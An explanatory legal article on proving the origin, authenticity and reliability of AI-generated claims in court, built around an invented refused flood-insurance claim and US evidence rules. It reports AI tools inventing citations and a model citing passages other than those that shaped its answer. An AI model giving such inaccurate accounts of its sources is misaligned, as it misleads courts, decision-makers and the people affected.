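# Provenance and Authentication of Machine-Generated Claims in Consequential Decisions

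## What has to be proved about a machine-generated claim

A machine-generated claim is a statement of fact or opinion that a computer system produced rather than a person. Examples include a chatbot's sentence about a drug's side effects and a facial recognition program's match between a suspect and a photograph. People act on such claims in court judgments, benefit and insurance decisions, lending, medical treatment and policing. These decisions are consequential because someone can lose money, care or liberty if the claim is wrong.

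When that person objects, somebody has to account for where the claim came from. Lawyers and computer scientists discuss this in terms of provenance and authentication. Provenance is the documented history of where an item came from, what produced it and what anyone did to it afterwards. Authentication means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Courts call that party the proponent and the party resisting the item the opponent. Database researchers studied provenance long before language models existed, and the World Wide Web Consortium has a standard model, PROV, for describing how a piece of data came about. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on misattributed numbers in articles that AI research agents write, builds on that tradition, which holds that nobody should trust a data item without a record of its derivation.

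### Claims, stored data, readings and fakes

A bank's database holds the deposits that its tellers keyed in. A printout from it can raise doubts about how the bank kept its records, but a person supplied the content and the computer only stored it. A rain gauge produces its own content through a fixed physical relation between the rain and the number on the display, which anyone can test with a measured jug of water. A machine-generated claim is an inference that the system drew from training data, instructions and perhaps some documents, and no person wrote or measured what it states.

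The line between an instrument's output and a machine's conclusion is blurry, and American rulemakers have struggled to draw it. The legal news service Law360 reported that a 2025 draft of a federal rule on machine-generated evidence excluded "the output of basic scientific instruments". Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" as a more precise label. "Conclusions" seems the better word, because a facial recognition match starts with a sensor, the camera, and ends with a judgement that two faces belong to one person.

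Fabricated recordings are a different problem, because the person offering one denies that a machine made it. In December 2023, a recording spread online that appeared to capture a Maryland high school principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. He received death threats and the school put him on leave. Months later, investigators established that the school's athletic director had fabricated it. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, call such material "unacknowledged" AI evidence, which one side presents as a record of a real event and the other calls a fake. With "acknowledged" AI evidence, both sides agree that a computer produced the item but dispute what supports it. A machine-generated claim is normally acknowledged evidence, though one of its sources can still be a fake.

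### A refused flood claim

In an invented case, a river floods a house in March 2026. The owner's policy covers flood damage only while the county's flood map places the house outside zone AE, a high-risk category on American flood maps. The insurer's claims handler asks an AI research assistant about the address, and on 14 April 2026 it returns a report containing the sentence "the county map put the house in zone AE from 12 May 2024". The report cites a county web page with the map, a second county page announcing the date the map took effect, and an engineer's letter placing the house inside the zone's boundary. The handler refuses the claim. The owner sues, which makes the insurer the proponent of the report and the owner its opponent.

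The insurer may not need the assistant's sentence. It could offer a certified copy of the map from the county instead, and the assistant's role in finding the map would not matter. This is the cheap and sensible course when one official document settles the point. It doesn't work if the county has since replaced its pages, if the claim combines several documents and none of them states it, or if the owner challenges the decision itself by arguing that the handler had no proper basis for refusing in April. In those cases, the insurer has to prove facts about the sentence and how it was produced.

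### How the assistant got its answer

The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. The system fetches documents because a model's knowledge is fixed when its training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model alone cannot answer questions about a client's files or yesterday's news, and cannot point to the passage that supports a correct answer.

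Software first cuts a collection of documents into short passages and indexes them. The handler then types a question, the query. The software may reword it or split it in two, for example into one search for the zone and another for the date. A search component compares each query with the indexed passages by shared words, similarity of meaning, or both, and returns the closest matches. Many systems then reorder these matches and trim or summarise them. The software puts the remaining passages and the question into a single text, the prompt. The model writes its answer from that prompt, with tags that link sentences to passages. The reader sees these tags as citations.

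So the model worked only from an excerpt of the county's web page, and possibly from a summary of that excerpt. Tang and colleagues describe a medical question-answering system, MedRGAG, that goes further. A model writes background documents to fill gaps in the search results, and the system then picks its evidence from both the retrieved and the written documents. Unless the records distinguish the two, a citation could lead back to text the system wrote. Early mistakes are also hard to see afterwards. A badly reworded query yields a weaker answer, in the review's words "with no trace of where it was lost".

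The sequence above is a pipeline, whose steps the designer fixed in advance. In an agent, the model's output determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The paper *AgentIR* (2026) reports that research agents often run more than 20 rounds of retrieval on one task. An expert can reconstruct much of a pipeline's route from its design, but an agent may take a different route the next time, so the insurer needs a record made during the run to prove what the agent did.

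### Five links

The insurer has to prove five things. Any one of them can fail while the others hold, and the owner can weaken the insurer's case by successfully challenging just one.

1. **The source exists and is genuine.** The county must really have published both pages, and the engineer must really have written the letter. Language models do cite things that do not exist. Peter Lauwers, the appeal judge who chairs Ontario's Civil Rules Committee, names invented citations and AI-edited quotations as the commonest AI problems at the appellate level, according to Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*. A document that looks right is not enough either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) separates claimed provenance, the origin that a text gives for itself, from authenticated provenance, an origin that somebody establishes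 by means outside the text. The engineer's letterhead is claimed provenance, and anyone who can type the letter can type the letterhead. The paper gives the point a formal version: if the same text could have come from either of two origins, nothing in the text identifies which one it was.

2. **The system retrieved the source at the stated time.** A printout made for trial proves little about what the assistant received on 14 April, because the county may have edited the page in between. Or there may have been no retrieval: the date could have come out of the model's training, with a plausible citation attached. The natural proof is a retrieval log, a record of what the system searched for, what it received and what the software put before the model. All three entries matter. Tang and colleagues point out that a test of the final answer alone cannot tell evidence that the system found and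 ignored from evidence that it never found.

3. **The source supports the claim, and the model drew the claim from it.** Researchers call the tie between a statement and its source attribution, and it involves two questions. Support asks whether the cited source backs the statement. Faithfulness asks whether the model actually relied on that source.

A person can check support by reading. Splitting the sentence helps because the zone and the date are separate claims, supported by separate pages. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026) recommends this for finance, with a status, linked evidence and a responsible owner for each small claim, so that an organisation can later audit why it approved or blocked something. Checking is harder when a source has many similar entries. In the machine-written results that *Beyond fabrication* examines, the same value often appears for different quantities, and the main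 difficulty is finding which entry a claim refers to. A county table with several hundred addresses but only a few dates would cause the same problem.

A reader cannot tell from an answer's text whether its citations are faithful, meaning that the cited passages are the ones that shaped the answer. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, gave a model ten passages and asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two correct passages. They then removed each passage in turn and had the model answer again. One of the two cited passages fell below their cut-off for influence, while seven uncited passages were above it. This is a single example with a small model, and the cut-off is relative to the other passages in the set, so the number seven deserves little weight. Still, a model may cite the correct passages even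 when others shaped its answer.

4. **The named model produced the claim.** *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the provenance of an AI system (which model, trained on what data, deployed by whom) from the provenance of what the system produces. The insurer has to join them and show that this version of this assistant wrote this sentence, in answer to a known prompt. The prompt belongs in the record because its wording can steer the answer. In a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, the plaintiffs' lawyers found that an expert witness for the manufacturer 3M had used ChatGPT for his report, more than 80% of it by their account. One of his prompts, as CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported in September 2026, was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding." Had the claims handler typed "show that this house was in zone AE", the assistant's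 sentence would deserve much less weight. Ontario's draft rules would let a court require the system's name, its training data, its inputs and its prompts, though Wilbur notes that the judge would have discretion over prompts, which may reveal a lawyer's strategy.

5. **The record has not changed since.** From April until trial, the report, the log and the saved pages sit on the insurer's computers, and the insurer has an interest in what they contain. Grimm, Capra and Joseph (2023) describe this as a regular difficulty with digital evidence: the proponent may have to convince the court that nobody altered or hacked it. One tool is a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. Its value depends on when somebody outside the insurer received it. If the owner's lawyer got the hash in April, she can compute it again at trial and compare. A hash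 that the insurer first computed the week before trial covers one week.

### Authentic, reliable, true

Even if the insurer proves all five links, the owner can still be right. The map may have taken effect on 12 May 2026, two months after the flood, and a county employee may have typed the year as 2024 on the page. The sentence would then be false even though the page is genuine, the assistant retrieved it, the page supports the sentence, the named model wrote the sentence, and nobody altered the file.

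Authentication, truth and reliability therefore have to be kept separate. Reliability depends on whether the method behind a claim tends to give correct results and whether somebody applied it properly. An assistant that gets 98 out of 100 flood-zone dates right is fairly reliable, but its date for the owner's house may be one of the two it got wrong. An assistant could also invent a citation for a house that really has been in zone AE since 2024, and the claim would be true but unsupported. None of the five links shows a court how often the assistant misreads maps. Somebody has to measure that by testing it on addresses where the answer is already known.

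A trial handles these questions at different stages. The judge decides whether the jury may consider an item, and the jury decides what is true. The judge applies one of two standards of proof. Under the sufficiency standard, the judge asks only whether the evidence is enough for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. Under the preponderance standard, the judge must find the fact in question more likely true than not.

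In practice, authenticity is much easier to prove than reliability. In American federal courts, authenticity usually has to meet only the sufficiency standard, under Rules 901 and 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, while the reliability of expert testimony has to meet the preponderance standard, under Rule 702. A colleague who recognises the engineer's signature could probably authenticate the letter, but no comparable witness could vouch for the assistant's reliability. The federal judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a draft explanatory note that makes the same distinction. It says that a certificate can authenticate a computer's output, but the opponent can still object that the output is unreliable. Under the note, judges would also consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit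 the output.

That note belongs to a proposal that is unlikely to be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes federal officials as "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules project. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, observes in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no existing rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Evidence rules also govern trials, so the claims handler did not have to satisfy them in April, and a lender or hospital does not have to satisfy them when making a decision.

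The five links in the chain differ in how much proof the law requires and how much technology can supply. A hash can establish whether a file has changed since April, but Faizan and Alharthi's removal test gives only an indication of whether a model relied on the page it cited.

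## How courts authenticate the output of a process or system

A federal judge in the flood case would turn first to Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Part (a) sets one test for everything from ransom notes to database printouts, and part (b) lists examples of evidence that passes it. Rule 902 lists items that a party can authenticate without calling a witness, and since December 2017 it has included machine records with a signed certificate.

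### The test in Rule 901(a)

The proponent must produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the proponent claims it is. How much the insurer must prove therefore depends on what it claims the report is. It has little to prove if it offers the report as "the document our claims handler received on 14 April", but a great deal if it offers the report as a correct statement of when the flood map took effect. Most of what it must prove in that case concerns reliability.

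The jury, not the judge, decides whether an item is genuine. In United States v. Evans (2013), the defendant had an Idaho birth certificate that the government called invalid. The trial judge found the government's witnesses credible and excluded the certificate. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was an error. Idaho's records office had issued the document, so a reasonable juror could find it genuine, and weighing the witnesses against it was the jury's job. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, includes Evans in a long list of cases in which judges or lawyers made mistakes about which questions belong to the judge and which to the jury.

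The simplest way to pass the test is testimony under Rule 901(b)(1) from a witness who knows that the item is what the proponent claims. The witness need not understand the machine. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, recounts United States v. Gafford (2025), in which a woman had tracked missing mail with an Apple AirTag. She was "not familiar with the internal operations of the device", and the defence argued that the prosecution should have shown that the device was accurate. The Eighth Circuit accepted her testimony about how she had used it.

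Rule 901(b)(9) is the example written for machines. It covers evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". The proponent must explain how the output was produced and show that outputs produced this way are accurate. Every other example in Rule 901(b) is about the particular item, such as a voice that somebody recognises or a letter with distinctive contents. Only 901(b)(9) mentions accuracy, and that word causes most of the difficulty in this area.

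### A tack on a satellite image

The best-known discussion of 901(b)(9) as applied to computer output is in United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado, a 2015 Ninth Circuit case. Border Patrol agents had arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally. He said he had still been on the Mexican side. One of the agents had read the coordinates of the arrest from a handheld GPS receiver. At trial the government offered a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack, labelled with those coordinates, north of the border.

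The defence objected that the Google Earth tack was hearsay. Nobody had testified about how the tack got there, and a person who places a tack by hand and labels it is making a statement. The appeal judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth and saw the program produce the same tack. They concluded that the program had made the tack, so the hearsay rules, which concern statements by people, did not apply.

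They then explained that doubts about a machine's reliability are a matter of authentication. If the defence had objected on that ground, the government would have had to "establish Google Earth's reliability and accuracy". It could have done so with testimony from a Google programmer or from a witness who regularly used and relied on the program. The defence had made no such objection, so these remarks did not decide the case, but later courts have relied on them.

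The tack was in the correct place only if the GPS receiver read the position correctly, somebody typed the numbers correctly, and Google Earth put those numbers at the right spot on the image. The judges' experiment tested only whether the program, given these numbers, produced this tack. The test worked because Google Earth handles the same coordinates the same way each time. A judge who typed the claims handler's question into the AI research assistant would learn much less, because the assistant might search differently, find a newer county page, or word its answer differently.

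### Certificates under Rules 902(13) and 902(14)

Before 2017, a party offering a machine record usually had to bring a technician to court to lay the foundation, even when the other side did not intend to dispute it. Rule 902(13) lets the party file a certificate instead if the record was "generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result". Rule 902(14) does the same for data copied from a device, storage medium or file if a "process of digital identification" shows that the copy matches the original. In practice, that process is nearly always a hash comparison.

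A "qualified person" signs the certificate. The rules do not define who qualifies, and the role carries no licence or official status. For a 902(14) certificate, the signer is typically the technician who made the copy. For a 902(13) certificate, it is someone who knows how the system works, which can be a demanding requirement. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* quotes a leading treatise by Victor Gold, which advises that if vouching for accuracy takes specialised knowledge, the certificate should show that the signer has it.

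The certificate must contain what the signer would have had to say as a witness, so a bare statement that the system works is not enough. In Magee v. Noe (2023), a court in Mississippi refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the attached certificates did not address the accuracy of the process. The proponent must also give the other side reasonable written notice before trial and let it inspect the record and the certificate. According to the drafters' note to the 2017 amendment, an opponent who wants to challenge the record may need that time to get technical information about the system and perhaps a forensic expert.

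A valid certificate in effect only replaces a live witness who would lay the foundation for the evidence. In the same note's example of a web page printout in a defamation case, a certificate can establish that the page is authentic, but the defendant can still deny having posted the statement on it. The arrangement is awkward for computer output, because the signer must state that the system produces accurate results, yet the opponent may still attack the result as unreliable.

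A 902(14) certificate for a November copy of the insurer's log would prove only that the copy matches the log as it stood when copied.

### Who decides, and how sure they must be

Rule 104 underlies Rule 901 and divides preliminary questions between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether a witness is qualified, whether a privilege exists and whether evidence is admissible. Under Rule 104(b), if evidence is relevant only if another fact is true, the judge checks whether there is enough proof for a jury to find that fact. Lawyers call this conditional relevance. In *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead*, Michael Berman, a Maryland lawyer who writes on electronic evidence, quotes the drafters' original illustration, in which a letter offered as an admission by Y has no value as proof unless Y wrote or authorised it.

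Rule 104(a) does not specify how sure the judge must be. The Supreme Court decided that question in Bourjaily v. United States (1987). Prosecutors had a recorded telephone call in which another man discussed a cocaine deal, and a rule would let them use his words against Bourjaily if the two had been conspirators. The Court held that the judge had to find the conspiracy more likely than not, which is the preponderance standard.

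A year later, Huddleston v. United States settled what 104(b) requires. The government accused Guy Huddleston of selling stolen videotapes and wanted to show he had earlier sold suspiciously cheap televisions. Those sales were evidence that he knew the tapes were stolen only if the televisions were stolen too. The Court held that when relevance depends on a fact like this, the judge "neither weighs credibility nor makes a finding" but looks at all the evidence and decides whether a jury could reasonably find the fact.

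There are two standards because jurors can correct some mistakes more easily than others. They will ignore a letter if they decide that Y never wrote it, but they may not notice when an expert uses a bad method, or may remember the conclusion anyway. Rule 702 therefore governs the reliability of expert testimony, while authenticity has a separate standard. The phrase "accurate result" in 901(b)(9) puts a question of reliability under the authenticity standard.

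### The August 2026 proposal

The Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), published for comment in August 2026, would rewrite Rule 104(a) and (b). A new sentence in part (a) would codify *Bourjaily* by requiring the proponent to establish a preliminary fact by a preponderance of the evidence unless the rules provide otherwise. The amendment would remove conditional relevance from part (b). For every question of relevance, the proponent would have to show that the jury "could reasonably find" the evidence relevant, and the judge could consider the item itself, other evidence, and common knowledge and experience.

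The argument for the first change is that lawyers cannot find the standard by reading the rule. Daniel Capra, a Fordham law professor who prepares the committee's research and drafts as its Reporter, blamed this omission for years of confusion over expert testimony. Many courts had treated the requirements of Rule 702 as questions for the jury, and the committee had to amend that rule in 2023 to stop them.

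The case for the second change comes mainly from Ronald Allen, a law professor at Northwestern, who argues that all relevance is conditional. Suppose the parties to a contract dispute whether there was an offer and acceptance, and also whether the person who signed had authority. Neither fact matters without the other, so calling either one "conditional" achieves nothing. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, one committee member had never seen the present wording cause trouble as a litigator or judge, and saw no problem for the amendment to fix. The committee approved both changes as a package without opposition. Changing (a) alone would have risked imposing the preponderance standard on ordinary questions of relevance.

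The Rule 901(a) threshold would not change, so a proponent could authenticate a printout on the same showing as today. The rule's text contains the words "sufficient to support a finding", which makes it one of the places where the rules "provide otherwise", and the proposed committee note lists Rule 901 among the situations that call for a lower standard.

Still, the proposal would change the rules around 901(a) in ways that could matter for machine output. The rules' original drafters explained authentication as a kind of conditional relevance. Without that concept, the low standard for authenticity would rest on the wording of 901(a) alone. The wording of the relevance rule and 901(a) would also differ slightly, so a judge could find an item relevant from common knowledge without any proof, while 901(a) would still require the proponent to produce evidence.

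The sharper contrast between the two standards would have the larger effect. Courts already disagree about which standard applies when prosecutors offer a handwritten note against a defendant who says the handwriting is not his. If his authorship is a question of authenticity, it is enough that a reasonable jury could find he wrote the note, the approach the Ninth Circuit took in 1995. If it is a condition for getting round the hearsay rule, the judge must find it more likely than not that he wrote it, as the Tenth Circuit held in 2014. Capra expects the new sentence in 104(a) to push courts towards the second answer. An AI system's accuracy can also play both roles, so the standard depends on whether a lawyer calls it a matter of authenticity under 901(b)(9), which gets the low standard, or of reliability, which gets the high one. The proposal does not specify which label is right.

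The Judicial Conference is taking comments until 15 February 2027, and the amendment could take effect no earlier than 1 December 2028. State courts have their own rules. Berman notes that Maryland's rule closely resembles the current federal one, so a Maryland judge would keep applying conditional relevance unless the state also amended its rule.

### What courts do with "an accurate result"

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports a small study of how courts use the rule in practice. A search of Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases, for federal opinions issued between 1 January 2020 and 1 April 2026 found 19 that dealt with authentication under the rule, 12 in civil cases and 7 in criminal cases. The courts found the evidence admissible, or potentially admissible, in 12 of the 19.

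Only two of the 19 proponents used 901(b)(9) to authenticate their evidence. The court named the rule as a suitable method in ten cases, and the opponent raised it in eight, often to complain that the proponent should have used it; these groups overlap slightly. Both proponents who used the rule succeeded, but two cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. In ten of the 17 cases where the proponent relied on something else, the evidence still passed authentication, or potentially did. Thirteen of the opinions mentioned a witness with knowledge as another way to authenticate the same item.

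Nineteen opinions in more than six years is very few for a rule that covers almost all computer output. The number probably understates the rule's use, because judges rarely write opinions about a foundation that nobody disputes. The opinions do show how judges reason when somebody objects, and in several of them the judge required accuracy before calling an item authentic.

A federal court in Louisiana, considering Google Earth screenshots of a policyholder's roof, relied on the Ninth Circuit's discussion of reliability and accuracy in Lizarraga-Tirado. A party needs to show far less than that to establish that a picture is a screenshot from Google Earth. Accuracy matters if the picture is offered to prove the roof's condition on a given day, but other rules govern that.

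The one case in the sample that involved AI went the same way. In United States v. Gogic (2025), prosecutors in New York had spreadsheets of messages from an encrypted platform, which software had allegedly decrypted and organised with the help of AI. They supplied a certificate of authenticity and asked the judge to admit the spreadsheets as a category. He refused because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. Origins are clearly a matter of authenticity, but reliability arguably is not, and Capra later noted that one could say the court erred by treating a reliability question as one of authentication. The result may well have been sensible, since a jury shouldn't see a machine's reconstruction of somebody's messages without some assurance that it is accurate. But the judge relied on a rule that officially requires only enough evidence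 for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine.

Some judges distinguish a program's output from the data it processes. In Loma Deli Grocery v. United States (2021), the court suggested that authenticating an algorithm's output would require an expert report, but authenticating the underlying data would not. This seems to be the most useful distinction in the sample for AI evidence.

### Should the rule go?

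In a 2025 article in the Marquette Law Review, Edward Imwinkelried, an influential American scholar of evidence law, argues for repealing Rule 901(b)(9). He calls it "an apple among oranges" because the other examples in 901(b) are ways of authenticating a particular writing, recording or image, while 901(b)(9) concerns a system that generates such items, each of which will then need authenticating. He argues that whether a system works is a scientific question, which the judge should answer under the higher standard, as with any other scientific method. If 901(b)(9) stays, a party with an AI tool can cite the rule's mention of accuracy and ask for the low standard.

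In an October 2025 memo, Capra conceded most of this, agreeing that the rule is "problematic" and that its accuracy requirement is misplaced. He opposed repeal because the rule also covers simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines, and deleting it could make their readings harder to authenticate. He also thought the danger for AI evidence would disappear if the judiciary adopted draft Rule 707, which would apply the reliability requirements for experts to AI output offered without an expert. Under the draft note in Furman's report, output that meets the expert standard automatically satisfies 901(b)(9), but satisfying 901(b)(9) is not enough for admission. The committee agreed in November 2025 that 901(b)(9) is "an odd fit for an authenticity rule" but set aside the question of repeal.

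The 19 opinions weaken Capra's practical objection but do not eliminate it. None concerned a scale or a blood pressure machine. Almost all involved computers, phones, GPS units or similar electronics, and a witness with knowledge could usually have authenticated the output. But a scale that nobody disputed would not have appeared in the sample, so the absence of scales is weak evidence.

The essay's better reason for keeping Rule 901(b)(9) comes from the changes to draft Rule 707. The version published in 2025 covered all "machine-generated evidence", but the revised version of May 2026 covers only the products of artificial intelligence. Under that version, a lay witness could present output from ordinary software to a jury with no check on its accuracy except the one in 901(b)(9). The essay concludes that 901(b)(9) should perhaps stay for now, although the check is in the wrong place. That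 seems right, and the argument is stronger while Rule 707 remains unadopted. But it is an argument for having a reliability rule, and Imwinkelried would presumably say that courts already have one in Rule 702. Capra's own view is that the federal rules have never required a reliability check on all evidence, only on categories that carry a special risk.

### England: presuming that the computer worked

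English law once demanded more than the American rules do. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party in a criminal case could not use a computer document to prove a fact without showing that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, recommended repeal in 1997. It considered the requirement a burden in the many cases where the computer had worked properly, and little help where it had not, because a computer can make errors that its operator cannot see. Parliament repealed the section in 1999.

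An older common-law presumption about mechanical instruments remained, and courts extended it to computers. They presume that the machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. If the opponent produces such evidence, the party relying on the machine has to prove that it worked. The weakness is in requiring the opponent to produce evidence first, because they must find signs of a fault in a system that the other side owns and runs.

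From 1999 the UK Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by the computer company that became Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. Horizon reported shortfalls that many of them could not explain. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that drew on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Sub-postmasters who blamed the software had no access to the records of its faults. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs capable of creating false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

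Poor disclosure also contributed. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. Proper disclosure would have given defendants the evidence they needed to challenge the presumption. The presumption made this failure much more damaging, because prosecutors did not have to prove that Horizon worked until somebody showed a reason to doubt it.

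The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. The call distinguished evidence that software generates from material that a device captures, such as a text message, much as American rulemakers have tried to do. Paul Marshall, a barrister who acted for sub-postmasters, and a group of lawyers and computer scientists had earlier proposed a remedy that would not affect most cases. A party relying on a computer would first disclose the computer's known errors, audits and record of changes, so that the opponent could see whether there was anything to dispute.

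An English judge would have some difficulty applying to the flood report the presumption that a computer was working properly. An accounting system that is working properly gets its sums right, but a language model can run exactly as its developer intended and still write the wrong year. The insurer's assistant was probably in working order on 14 April, but presuming so would barely help a court decide whether the sentence is accurate.

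### The flood report under the American rules

The insurer's easiest step is to call the claims handler. Under Rule 901(b)(1), she can testify that she typed the question, that this report appeared on her screen, and that the printout is the same report. This would authenticate the printout as the report she received. If the dispute is about whether she had a basis for refusing the claim in April, the insurer may need no further authentication.

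If the insurer wants to use the report to prove the date itself, it will probably rely on Rule 901(b)(9), and the handler's testimony won't help. Someone from the assistant's supplier would have to describe how the assistant searched and wrote its answer, and if the assistant is an agent, that witness would need the log of the 14 April run.

The insurer must also show that the process produces an accurate result. Suppose a test by the supplier confirms the success rate imagined earlier, 98 correct flood-zone dates out of 100. A judge who applies the wording of 901(a) would ask whether a reasonable juror could find the process accurate, and that rate would probably be enough. A judge who follows Gogic would apply the same rule but want to know more, such as whether the test included addresses whose maps the county had recently changed, and whether the assistant had to combine two pages, as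 it did here. Even if the insurer succeeded, it would win only a finding of authenticity. The owner could still object that the sentence is an expert's conclusion without an expert, or that the county's page is hearsay.

Under Rule 902(13), the insurer would not need a live witness on this point, but someone would still have to sign a certification. An engineer at the supplier could honestly certify the logging software, which records each query, page and answer by fixed steps that she can describe and test. It would be harder for her to certify the assistant's sentences, because she would have to state that a system that sometimes writes fluent errors "produces an accurate result". If her company warns its customers to check the answers, the owner's lawyer will quote that warning.

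So the insurer would do better to split the report, as Loma Deli suggests. One certificate under 902(13) would cover the log as a machine record, and another under 902(14) would cover the copy of the log and the saved county pages. If the supplier had kept a hash since April, the second certificate could show that the copies matched the data from the day of the search. The judge could then accept that the assistant fetched the county's page on 14 April and returned the sentence about zone AE. The owner could still argue that a county employee had typed the wrong year, which nobody at the supplier could confirm or refute.

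## Why authentic machine output can still be excluded

Even if the judge in the flood case accepts the report as authentic, the owner can object that nobody has shown that the assistant's method is reliable, and that its sentence is hearsay because it repeats what people wrote outside court. In a criminal case, a defendant could also argue that the Constitution gives him the right to confront his accusers.

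### Expert testimony and Rule 702

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified expert give an opinion if the proponent shows that four things are more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the expert had enough facts or data to work from;
- (c) the principles and methods behind the testimony are reliable;
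- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The 2023 amendment put the "more likely than not" burden into the text of Federal Rule of Evidence 702. It also changed paragraph (d), which had required the expert to have applied the methods reliably. The paragraph now requires the opinion itself to reflect a reliable application of those methods, so an expert with a sound method may not claim more certainty than the method supports.

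The judge's duty to screen methods comes from Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993). The Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Some states still use the older test from Frye v. United States (1923), which requires only that a novel scientific method be generally accepted in its field.

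When an expert uses an AI tool, these questions also apply to the tool. The law firm Willkie warns in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) that an expert who cannot explain how the tool reached its output, or which sources it drew on, risks exclusion. The Supreme Court held in General Electric v. Joiner (1997) that an expert's own say-so cannot connect the data to the conclusion, a point that Faegre Drinker's *Treat Your AI Like an Opposing Expert* (2026) applies to lawyers checking AI output. Software's say-so cannot connect them either. If the insurer hired a hydrologist who used the assistant to find the county's map and then read the map herself, the assistant's error rate would hardly matter. But if she only read the assistant's sentence aloud, her knowledge would add nothing under (a), and the insurer would need to prove the assistant's reliability under (c)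 and (d).

Rule 703 may offer a way round exclusion, because it lets experts rely on inadmissible material if others in their field reasonably would. At a January 2026 hearing, the Florida defence lawyer Christina Cambo gave the example of a radiologist who relies on an AI diagnostic tool (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2026). The risk of avoiding exclusion this way is real but limited, because the radiologist's opinion must still satisfy Rule 702.

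### What courts have required of chatbot output

In most rulings so far, judges have asked whether a human expert did the thinking. In the bankruptcy of Celsius Network, a cryptocurrency lender, an expert submitted a 172-page report that AI had written within 72 hours on his instructions. He testified that a person would have needed over 1,000 hours. The judge excluded the report as unreliable in 2023. The Drug & Device Law Blog's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026) endorses that result.

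In Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools, by contrast, a New York judge ruled in April 2025 that an expert who had used ChatGPT could testify. The plaintiff's expert, Mark Lehnert, had decades of experience in product design but no engineering degree. He concluded that the maker of an axe should have pinned its head to the handle. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT how best to secure a hammer head, and its answer matched his conclusion. According to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*, the judge held a Daubert hearing and saw "little risk" that ChatGPT had impaired Lehnert's judgement. The testimony was allowed because ChatGPT had contributed almost nothing to it, so the ruling does not help a party whose proof is the chatbot's answer.

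Courts have excluded expert testimony that cites invented sources. In Kohls v. Ellison (2025), a challenge to a Minnesota law on deepfakes, the judge excluded a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, because it cited articles that did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the judge did not fault him for using AI in his research. In 2026, a federal court in western Washington held that invented citations made an expert's opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyer admitted helping to prepare the expert reports and blamed two AI tools that she said she did not understand. In what appears to be the same case, Mealey's' *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment*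 (2026) reports that the plaintiff, a nurse suing over an Army court-martial, then lost without a trial.

A 2025 ruling in the litigation over valsartan, a blood pressure drug, was more lenient. It declined to exclude the opinions of an expert who had cited non-existent sources supplied by an AI tool, because the opinions otherwise came from a reliable method. The ruling, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), suggested that he might be cross-examined about the sources and that the defence might recover costs. The district judge granted summary judgment in the case and treated the appeal on this point as moot.

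The better question in such cases is probably whether the opinion still has sufficient facts and data without the false source. If it does, the citation damages the expert's credibility, which a jury can judge. If it doesn't, the proponent has not met requirement (b).

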